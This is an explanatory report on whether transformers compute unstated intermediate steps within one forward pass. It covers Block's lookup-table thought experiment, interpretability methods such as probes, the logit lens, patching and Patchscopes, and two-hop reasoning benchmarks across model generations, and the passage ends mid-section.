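# Evidence that transformers compute intermediate latent variables during a forward pass

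## What the evidence has to show: lookup tables, interacting states and the forward pass

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text through all its layers to those probabilities. A longer reply takes many passes, one for each word or piece of a word the network adds.

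Some questions seem to need an intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, most people who work it out think of Texas before answering Austin. A transformer can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". It may have worked out Texas internally and used it to reach the answer. In that case Texas was an intermediate variable, which is a quantity or concept that the network works out from the input and uses to produce its output, without writing it. Or training may have left a direct link from "Dallas", "state" and "capital" to "Austin". The printed answer is the same either way, so researchers look inside the network during the forward pass and alter what they find to see whether the answer changes.

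Before transformers existed, philosophers had asked how thinking out an answer differs from finding it on a list, and people still use one of their thought experiments to frame the question.

### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A large team of programmers lists every string of sentences a typist could produce in that time, and keeps the strings in which one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine searches its list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. Block also describes a tidier version, a branching tree with one stored reply for each thing the judge might type next.

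Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, even if only one of them is intelligent.

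The machine would be absurdly large. Block takes an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them are meaningful, and allows a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. He says the size does not weaken his argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. But size matters a great deal for a real network, which has a fixed number of parameters to store things in.

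Two papers dispute Block's argument that the machine lacks intelligence because it looks up its answers. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table need not come from programmers thinking up replies. An automatic procedure could take a working computational model of a mind and convert it, step by step, into a table with the same behaviour, as a compiler speeds up a program by working out results beforehand. McDermott argues that anyone willing to credit the original program with mental states has no obvious ground for denying them to the converted one. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If either objection holds, looking things up at the moment of answering does not prove that intelligence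 is absent. Neither objection affects the narrower question of whether a given network *is* looking things up, which experiments can test. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis about a language model, which evidence has to rule out.

### What the machine lacks

Block admits that he cannot say much about the missing ingredient beyond calling it a "richness" of information processing. Elsewhere in the article, he mentions as plausible the view that intelligence consists in having mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that change in response to one another and to the senses. That view suggests the interaction criterion, which requires internal states to causally affect one another in producing the output.

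The tree version of the machine is an example of what the criterion excludes. Its place in the tree changes as the conversation goes on, and earlier remarks determine which branch it reaches. But the reply stored at that branch was there before the conversation began. Nothing that happened at an earlier branch shaped that reply, and no stored reply affects another.

Taken alone, the criterion is weak, because the parts of a car engine also act on one another. Splitting it into four requirements helps make it a meaningful test of a neural network. Neither Block nor his critics draw up this list. This report uses it as a working breakdown because the experiments on transformers test rather different things.

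- Inference: the network works the state out and does not copy it from the input.
- Use: later computation reads the state, so that a different state would have led to a different output.
- Interaction: what the state does depends on at least one other internal state.
- Recombination: the state can enter combinations that the training text never supplied.

An invented prompt illustrates all four. Given "Marta mixed blue and yellow paint. A traffic light of that colour means", the network continues with "go".

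The word "green" does not occur in the prompt, so if researchers find a state inside the network that stands for green, the network has inferred it. A state that stands for yellow would not show inference, because the network could copy "yellow" from the prompt. To test whether the network uses the green state, researchers replace it with a red one partway through the forward pass and leave everything else unchanged. If the continuation changes from "go" to "stop", later computation used the colour, whereas if it stays at "go", the green state was a by-product.

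If the second sentence instead asks for a gem of that colour, the network answers "emerald", or "ruby" after the researchers replace green with red. The same replacement has a different effect here because the network combines the colour with a different internal state, the one for the kind of thing being asked about. Finally, suppose the sentence asks how many points the snooker ball of that colour is worth (three for green, one for red), and that no training text ever mentioned paint mixing and snooker together. If the network still answers "three", and "one" after the replacement, then it can use its internal state for green in new contexts, rather than only as part of a memorised phrase about traffic.

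Interaction is the hardest of the four to pin down. Suppose the state for green adds one point each to the scores of "go", "emerald" and "three", whatever the question, and the state for gems adds one point each to "emerald", "ruby" and "sapphire". "Emerald" then has the highest score, with two points. The answer depended on both states, but neither changed what the other did, because the network just added two fixed lists. Researchers can test for this by measuring how many points "emerald" loses when they remove green, once with the question about gems and once with the question about traffic lights. Equal losses suggest a sum, while a loss that appears only with the gem question suggests interaction in the stricter sense. Summed lists are arguably already more than Block's machine has, but they fall far short of one thought leading to another.

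### One forward pass, step by step

Before the first layer, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and incorporates information about the token's position in the text.

From then on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It is the only way the layers communicate, and it does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in different directions.

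Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For a position $t$, a head gives each position $s$ up to and including $t$ a weight $A_{ts}$, with the weights adding up to one, reads something from the vector at each, and adds the weighted total to the vector at $t$:

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

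The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads and $W_O$ how it writes the result. Then comes the feedforward part, a small network (the literature often calls it an MLP) that works on one position at a time and cannot see the others. It also adds its result to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the whole layer comes to

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $x_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ on entering layer $l$, $a_t^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_t^{(l)}$ is what the feedforward part adds. Attention computes its term from the vectors at positions 1 to $t$. The feedforward part reads $x_t^{(l)} + a_t^{(l)}$, so it already has the material that attention has just brought in. After the last layer the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a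 standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

A transformer could process the sentence about Marta's paint as follows. At "paint", attention in an early layer brings in "blue" and "yellow", and a feedforward part adds a vector for green. Some layers later, attention at the last word, "means", copies green from "paint" and the traffic light from "light". A feedforward part there combines the two and adds a vector that the unembedding turns into a high score for "go". The architecture makes this route possible but does not require a network to use it.

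The update formula also determines which states can influence which others. The vector at layer $l+1$ and position $t$ depends only on vectors at layer $l$ and positions up to $t$, so a state can affect only later layers, at its own position and later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies on this when it traces a small change at one layer and position to its effects on the final layer at that position and every later one. These limits apply to any claim about a middle step. Green cannot alter the network's processing of the word "blue" in any layer, because "blue" comes before it. If green forms in layer 40, it also cannot reach a feedforward part in layer 20, even if that part holds the right fact about traffic lights.

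### Writing the steps down instead

A network can get around the second restriction by writing. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it writes "green", that token joins the input, and the next pass processes it from the first layer, so every layer can use it. The later pass can also attend to the vectors at older positions, but a vector from layer 40 is available only from layer 40 upwards. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) conclude in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only way for information from later layers of a transformer to get back to earlier ones.

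Their paper also measures how much computation can happen between one readable token and the next. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between those tokens. Adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, so the depth of a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of size $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest model they analyse and 11,662 for the largest. These bounds leave plenty of room for an intermediate step or two, but they don't show whether any trained network uses that room.

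Any function can be computed by a fairly shallow circuit if the circuit can be as large as needed, because it can be a giant lookup table with an entry for every possible input. The definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use therefore admits only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. A lookup table uses storage in place of sequential work, which is what Block meant when he wrote that his machine would "substitute memory for intelligence".

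This picture of the forward pass holds for standard transformers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a related measure of depth closely follows the number of layers across most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also report a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But newer designs that feed internal vectors back into the network in place of words could greatly increase the depth, so a single pass without written output would no longer imply a short computation.

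### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have two ways of reading a state from the residual stream and two common ways of changing one. These methods establish different things, and much of the argument over the experiments comes from treating them as interchangeable.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given variable from a network's activations, the numbers in its vectors at some layer and position. For the paint example, they would run thousands of mixing prompts, label each resulting vector with the correct colour, train the probe on some of the vectors and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain enough information to recover the colour. It doesn't show that the network has worked the colour out, because the vectors might hold only "blue" and "yellow" and the probe might be doing the mixing. A very simple probe is less likely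 to do the mixing itself, which is why it can matter so much whether a probe is linear.

Even if a probe decodes a variable perfectly from a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses the variable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding "merely correlational" and give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to prefer "are" to "is", and a probe can find whether the subject is singular or plural in its activations. Lasri and colleagues (2022) tied that information to the model's choice by erasing it and finding that the model's verb agreement got worse.

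Transformers probably carry information they don't use, because by-products accumulate in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer actively removes it, and that each later layer reads only some of the stream's directions. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, reaches the same conclusion through the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state that reliably accompanies some feature of the world represents that feature only once the system has come to use the state because of that connection. In Dretske's well-known example, a soprano sings a word meaning "love" and shatters a glass. The pitch broke the glass and the word played no part, although a listener could have decoded it from the same sound wave.

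The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's final output step to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of words. Since there is no classifier that could do the mixing, "green" near the top of the list is better evidence of inference than a successful probe, but a poor list is weak evidence of anything. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible words on two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that the output is hard to interpret even where the method seems to work, because the network may represent the same thing differently from one layer to the next. *Verbalizable Representations* tries to correct for this drift with what it calls a Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the vector shifts the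 final layer, averages that over a thousand prompts, and then applies the output step. These methods only read the vectors, so a high rank for "green" could mean that the network is using green, or only that "green" is a word it might print.

To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers intervene by changing the activation during the forward pass and observing the output. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. For example, one run of the snooker question could mix blue and yellow paint (green, three points) and another could mix red and white (pink, six points). Researchers copy the vector at "paint" from the blue-and-yellow run into the red-and-white run at the same layer, then let the pass continue. If the answer changes from "six" to "three", that vector carried the information responsible for the change, and the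 researchers know a layer and a position where that information was present.

The experimenters don't yet know what information the vector carried, because they copied all of it, and it may contain "blue" and "yellow" as well as green. A better donor would be a run that arrives at green another way, for instance from a sentence about the colour of grass. If the vector from that run also produces "three", the colour is the likely cause, since the two runs have little else in common.

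A swap is more selective. It removes the representation of one concept and puts another in its place. In the version that *Verbalizable Representations* uses, the researchers first find a direction for each concept, say $v_g$ for green and $v_r$ for red, and split the activation into its part along those two directions and a remainder:

$$h = c_g v_g + c_r v_r + h_{\text{rest}} \;\longrightarrow\; h' = c_r v_g + c_g v_r + h_{\text{rest}}$$

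The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged. It is persuasive because it predicts a particular new answer. Almost any damage to a network will keep it from answering "go", but making it answer "stop" takes a more specific change. The direction for red could still make the word "stop" more likely by itself, with no reasoning about traffic lights in between. Repeating the identical swap with the gem question and the snooker question tests this explanation, because a fixed push towards "stop" cannot also produce "ruby" and "one". A long enough list of fixed pushes could produce all three answers, as with the summed lists discussed earlier, so we also need to measure how the size of each push varies with the question.

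Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. If swapping the colour changes nothing, the network may not have used green, or it may have had a second copy of green at another position or a direct link to the answer alongside the middle step. A successful intervention shows that the network can respond to a state that researchers inserted and, at best, that this state contributes to the answer in normal operation, but not that it fully accounts for the answer.

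### How much a table would have to hold

A system that stores finished answers needs a separate entry for every question, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Take a closed world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, such as "mother of" or "employer of", where every relation leads from each entity to exactly one other. There are 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 one-step questions. A two-hop question chains two relations ("the employer of Ana's mother"), and there are 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 of those. With three relations there are 8,000,000. In general, $N$ entities and $R$ relations give $N \times R^k$ questions of $k$ steps. In this example, a system that composes, feeding the result of one lookup into the next, can answer all the questions from the 20,000 one-step entries.

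The network size needed to store these tables depends on how much information each parameter can hold. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on made-up biographies and about 3.6 bits for models trained on random sequences. Naming one entity out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 20,000 single facts take roughly 100,000 parameters, the two-hop table 2 million and the three-hop table 40 million.

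The figure for composition needs a correction, though, because information in a single pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, and in a standard transformer each layer has its own weights. A fact stored only in an early layer can't be looked up once the middle entity has formed, so a network may have to store the facts twice, once for each hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) looked for signs of this by measuring how much information small transformers of various sizes could hold about two-hop questions. When the models answered in one pass, the results fitted two separately stored functions, applied in sequence, much better than the alternatives. When four-layer models wrote out the middle step first, they exceeded the capacity limit that storing the facts twice would impose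 and came close to the capacity expected from reusing a single store. The paper calls the one-pass result inconclusive, because the range of model sizes was limited and the one-hop models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter, where the argument assumes 2.

| Steps in the question | Entries, finished answers | Entries, one copy of the facts per step | Entries, one shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
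| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |

Even with duplicate storage, composition needs only 20,000 more entries for each added step, while the lookup table grows twentyfold. Transformers do seem to learn savings of this general kind during training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports that they store facts more efficiently when the data have two-hop structure.

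The counting doesn't settle the matter, however. Forty million parameters is small for a language model, so a large network could store the whole table for a toy world of this size. With a million entities and a thousand relations, the two-hop table alone would have a trillion entries, which would be much harder to store. But a network doesn't need the whole table, because people ask about a small, popular fraction of the possible chains. Many of those answers already appear in the training text, and a network could memorise them and fail on the rest. A direct link of this kind, from question to answer without the middle entity, is a shortcut. It needs far less storage than Block's machine, and for any single correct answer it is the default explanation, which other evidence has to rule out.

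## Answering two-hop questions without writing the middle step

A two-hop question combines two facts linked by an unstated item, called the bridge entity, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. To test whether a model can chain facts internally, researchers first check that it knows both facts by asking about each separately. Then they ask the combined question and accept only an immediate answer, with no chain of thought.

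Language models often fail to answer two-hop questions without writing the middle step, even when they can answer each hop separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the usual name for this shortfall, the compositionality gap, to Press and colleagues (2023). Correct answers are harder to interpret than failures, because a model can get a two-hop question right without combining the two facts.

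### How a shortcut forms

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out the year, 1984, and then the host country. But Johansson is American, and many web pages must mention her and the United States together. Training adjusts a network to predict each word from the words before it, so each of these pages can strengthen the link from her name to that country. That link is enough to produce the right answer, even if no page mentioned her birth and the Olympics together.

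A model can skip the bridge entity in two other ways. It can guess a common answer, such as the United States, which is a good guess for many questions about countries. It can also take part of the answer from the question's wording. If asked for the capital of the country whose central bank is the Bank of Mexico, it could produce "Mexico City" by repeating the word "Mexico" from the question.

In 2024 Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, that tries to close all three routes. They left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, chose their relations and facts with this in mind, and removed cases where a model might guess or exploit a partial match. Their measure, latent composability, counts only questions where the model knows both single facts:

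$$\frac{\text{questions where the model knows both facts and answers the two-hop question at once}}{\text{questions where the model knows both facts}}$$

The best models of the time reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% when it was a year. An average over the whole dataset would therefore mean little, because it would depend mainly on the mix of question types. It is unclear why countries are so much easier. Perhaps countries appear so often in text as properties of people or companies that models retrieve them early, in a form that later layers can use, while few other facts depend on a birth year.

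The 80% figure is good evidence against the view that models only memorise two-hop answers, but it depends on how well the filter removed questions whose names occur together in the training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so outside researchers can only estimate which questions to remove.

### Teaching a model facts that nobody had written

Inventing the facts avoids the need to filter. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a small set of new texts. They made up 693 triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the triplets, the training texts included the two single facts and also the combined question with its answer, so that the models could learn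 to combine facts. For the other 243, the texts included only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 different phrasings. The researchers then tested the models with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

All four models, including GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3 8B, had learned the single facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the spouse's name first, but no better than chance when they had to answer without writing it. Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability that the two open models gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for cities drawn at random from the other test answers, so neither model favored the correct one.

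The order of the layers is one possible cause, since the network may identify the spouse too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, giving an accuracy of around 50%. They also forced the right order by training only early layers on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces, but the models still failed. They then added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the spouse in a middle layer. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

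Accuracy did rise above zero when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful two-hop reasoning, but they tentatively suggest that Russ becomes directly predictive of Showing. That is a shortcut, so the result is better read as a small demonstration of how shortcuts form.

Mixing invented and real facts gave much stronger evidence of composition. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model could already know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each and 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones,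 and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing anything first. It would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew, so it seems to have combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both.

Memorisation can't explain the 20%. Nadia did not exist before the experiment, so the original training text could not have linked her to Odersky, and the fine-tuning text mentioned Scala but not Odersky. The model could connect the two names only through Scala. Guessing popular answers can't explain the result either, because the model gave the correct answers much more probability than random ones.

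Balesni and colleagues go further and say that no shortcut could have produced above-chance results, which is slightly too strong for some question types. One of their examples gives Nadia's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could link the surname to facts about Finland without using the invented fact. Nothing in the name suggests Scala, though, so the argument holds for questions of that kind.

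Nobody has fully explained why the network fails to combine two invented facts but can combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents a name differently as an output than as an input. It learns to produce Hay as an output from "Russ is married to Hay", and to respond to Hay as an input from "Hay was born in Showing", so the first lookup may deliver Hay in a form that the second can't use. Scala appears in training text in far more ways than an invented spouse does, which may have brought the two forms closer together, but the experiments did not test this. The failure may also be due more to fine-tuning than to transformers themselves. Each invented spouse appeared in only two single facts and one combined question, and small transformers trained from scratch learn to combine facts only when combined questions are common enough relative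 to single facts.

### Numbers as the middle step

Researchers can also connect real facts in ways that hardly anyone would write about. An example is the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are easy to find, but few writers have had a reason to mention Tesla and radon together.

Each question in a test from January 2026 starts from a whole number, usually the answer to a first question, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The number then identifies an element by atomic number, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year (1900 plus the number). There may be a further hop to the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

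The templates allow so many answers that always giving the most common one, or guessing the intermediate number, would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which writers use almost as a second name for Andrew Johnson, because a model could treat the phrase as a name and answer in one hop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, and 99.7% of the single steps, so neither missing knowledge nor flawed questions can explain most of its failures without written reasoning.

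| Model, answering at once | Two-hop, question alone | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, question alone | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored at most 9.7% and 3.9%. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It is the same for every question and the model doesn't write it, so it can't contain a written middle step. It gives the network 300 or more extra positions for parallel computation. The number of layers between question and answer stays the same, so the gain suggests that the models were limited by how much they could compute in parallel or how many chances they had to retrieve a fact, as well as by depth.

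Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because Google does not let users switch off its reasoning. To work around this, the test supplied the start of the model's reply and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but a limit of 20 tokens per response left little room for it, and accuracy should not have fallen to near chance at four hops if the model was writing out its steps.

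A related test compares looking up two facts independently with using one result to look up another. When asked to add two numbers that can be looked up independently, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 86%. On similar questions that asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 36% and 7%. Models are very good at naming an element from its atomic number, so most of the drop probably comes from having to look up a fact using a number they have just computed.

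### Models from later in 2026

The models behind the Yang and Balesni scores are now several generations old. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in October with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it knew. The three models they report in detail, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, had 37–64% accuracy at two hops and at most 12% at four or more.

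Their filter against shortcuts is looser than that of Yang and colleagues. It excludes a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain, or if one entity appears in the name of an earlier one. But two names can appear together on thousands of web pages without a direct link in Wikidata. For example, many pages about *Jaws* may give its director's birth year, which is the answer to one of their sample questions. Shortcuts could therefore account for some of the 37–64%.

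The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains. Three-hop accuracy was still at least 94%. So the models can follow a chain in one pass, but they struggle to chain facts from memory. This fits the architecture, because attention gives every layer access to the prompt, whereas a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it.

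Even when the prompt states both facts, models need a lot of training to learn to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models trained in-house, with up to 8 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more only by naming someone from the first group who shared their birth year, and asked for the birth year of one of these three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and no model reliably beat that. Changing the wording or the answer format did not help.

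Models have nevertheless improved steadily on a wider range of tasks without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and estimated how long people need to answer questions that each model gets right half the time. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward, Gould and Woodruff acknowledge that the benchmarks include some plain recall, so this is a less direct measure of reasoning than two-hop accuracy.

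OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released around the beginning of September 2026, is well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on chained questions. One set of prompts lengthens the same chain step by step. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt identified Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also identified the Danube only as the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra fell to 20%. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of these runs.

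Repeated attempts at one question measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how many others it could answer. Guessing is also easier here than in the January test, because most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only a few light elements as likely answers. Luck could explain Astra's 20% but not its perfect score on the Belgrade question, and there is no obvious shortcut from Belgrade to the right element.

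Astra may not be a standard transformer, though. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses reports that it is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same block of layers more than once. Looping would remove one of the obstacles described earlier, because a fact stored in an early layer would be available again the second time through, after the bridge entity had formed. The network would not need a second copy of the fact. If the reports are right, Astra's scores are weak evidence about what a model can do in a single pass through a stack of different layers. But looping is unlikely to explain the whole trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better reasoning without a chain of thought partly to changes in architecture and partly to base models that predict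 text better.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Of the four requirements listed earlier, accuracy bears most directly on recombination. Llama's training text never paired Nadia with Odersky, and few if any writers had paired Tesla with radon, so a model that answers such questions correctly more often than chance is combining facts in a way its training text did not. Block's machine could do this only if its programmers had prepared an entry for each question.

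Accuracy is much weaker evidence about inference and use. The network must contain information that distinguishes 86 from 85, or the model could not choose radon over astatine. That information might be a distinct state for the number 86, which a later layer uses to find the element, or it might be spread over many weak associations that do not together represent a number.

The Nadia result has a similar gap, because the network could get the same 20% score without a two-step lookup. Fine-tuning may have changed how the network processes her name, so that the name raises the scores of everything associated with Scala at once, including Odersky. The word "creator" would then raise the scores of people who have created something, and Odersky would rank highest because both words raise his score. The network would be using its knowledge of Scala, but by adding two fixed sets of scores, without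 forming a state for Scala that a second lookup reads.

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is just as ambiguous, because the model may never have computed the bridge entity, or may have computed it too late or in a form that the next lookup could not use. Researchers can often decode the bridge entity from open models' activations even when the answer is wrong.

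## Finding the unstated middle entity inside open models

The weights of open models are public, so anyone can read and change a model's vectors during a forward pass. Researchers have looked in these vectors for the bridge entity of two-hop questions and tested whether the answer depends on it. Most of the models they studied have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024.

### Scoring recall of Stevie Wonder

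The prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" refers to Stevie Wonder without naming him. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts like this in three Llama 2 models. The researchers, some of whom later built SOCRATES, applied the logit lens at each layer to the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They recorded the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name, which they call the recall score.

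They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Wonder. One altered prompt mentions the singer of "Thriller", and another mentions a plagiarist of "Superstition". If the model identifies the singer, Wonder should score higher with the original description than with the altered ones.

Across 45,595 prompts about people, places and companies, the bridge entity's recall score usually fell when the prompt no longer described that entity. Changing the first entity (here, the song) lowered the score 71% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion one, compared with 50% expected by chance. Keeping the song and changing only the relation lowered it 63% and 76% of the time. The second comparison is stronger evidence, because a simple association between "Superstition" and Wonder would raise his score in both versions of the prompt.

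Each of these figures is from the layer that gave the best result. For the smallest model, which scored 71%, that was the last layer, where no later computation can use the vector. A high score there means only that the model is inclined to print Wonder's name next, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder".

To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues nudged the vector $x$ at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score $r$ fastest:

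$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \, \nabla_x r(x)$$

They then checked whether a very small nudge made the model's output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The comparison covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A model that has the wrong name for Wonder's mother can still pass by giving the same wrong name both times.

The nudge helped in 64% of prompts for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts when the first test changed the song, compared with 25% by chance. But given its separate success rates on the two tests, it would pass both about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64) even if the successes were independent. If some prompts triggered the full two-step route and others did not, the two successes should coincide more often than that.

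Results differed widely between types of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. Questions about the national anthem of a country identified only by its president did well in all three models. Countries were also the easiest bridge entities in SOCRATES.

The second-hop evidence is probably weak partly because of the test. It changes one vector at one layer, in a direction that makes a *word* more likely, but the model may use other directions to look up Wonder's mother. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that their results may be a lower bound. This limitation doesn't obviously explain why first-hop recall improved with model size while the second hop did not.

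### Decoding a vector with a second prompt

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the bridge entity would have to form for later layers to use it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works better there, which copies a vector from the prompt under study into a second prompt and lets the model continue from that point. One second prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with "x". The copied vector replaces the one at "x", and the pattern leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector represents. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

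When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last word of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the decoded text first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. Their method can therefore show a model's representation of an entity forming over several layers.

Decoding can also make an entity appear too early. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers that process the copied vector can add information it did not contain. Suppose a vector holds only "performer" and "the song Imagine". The remaining layers might look up the performer and output "John Lennon". A successful decoding therefore shows that the model can work out Lennon from this vector, but not that it had already done so when the vector was copied.

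Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied Patchscopes to prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly.

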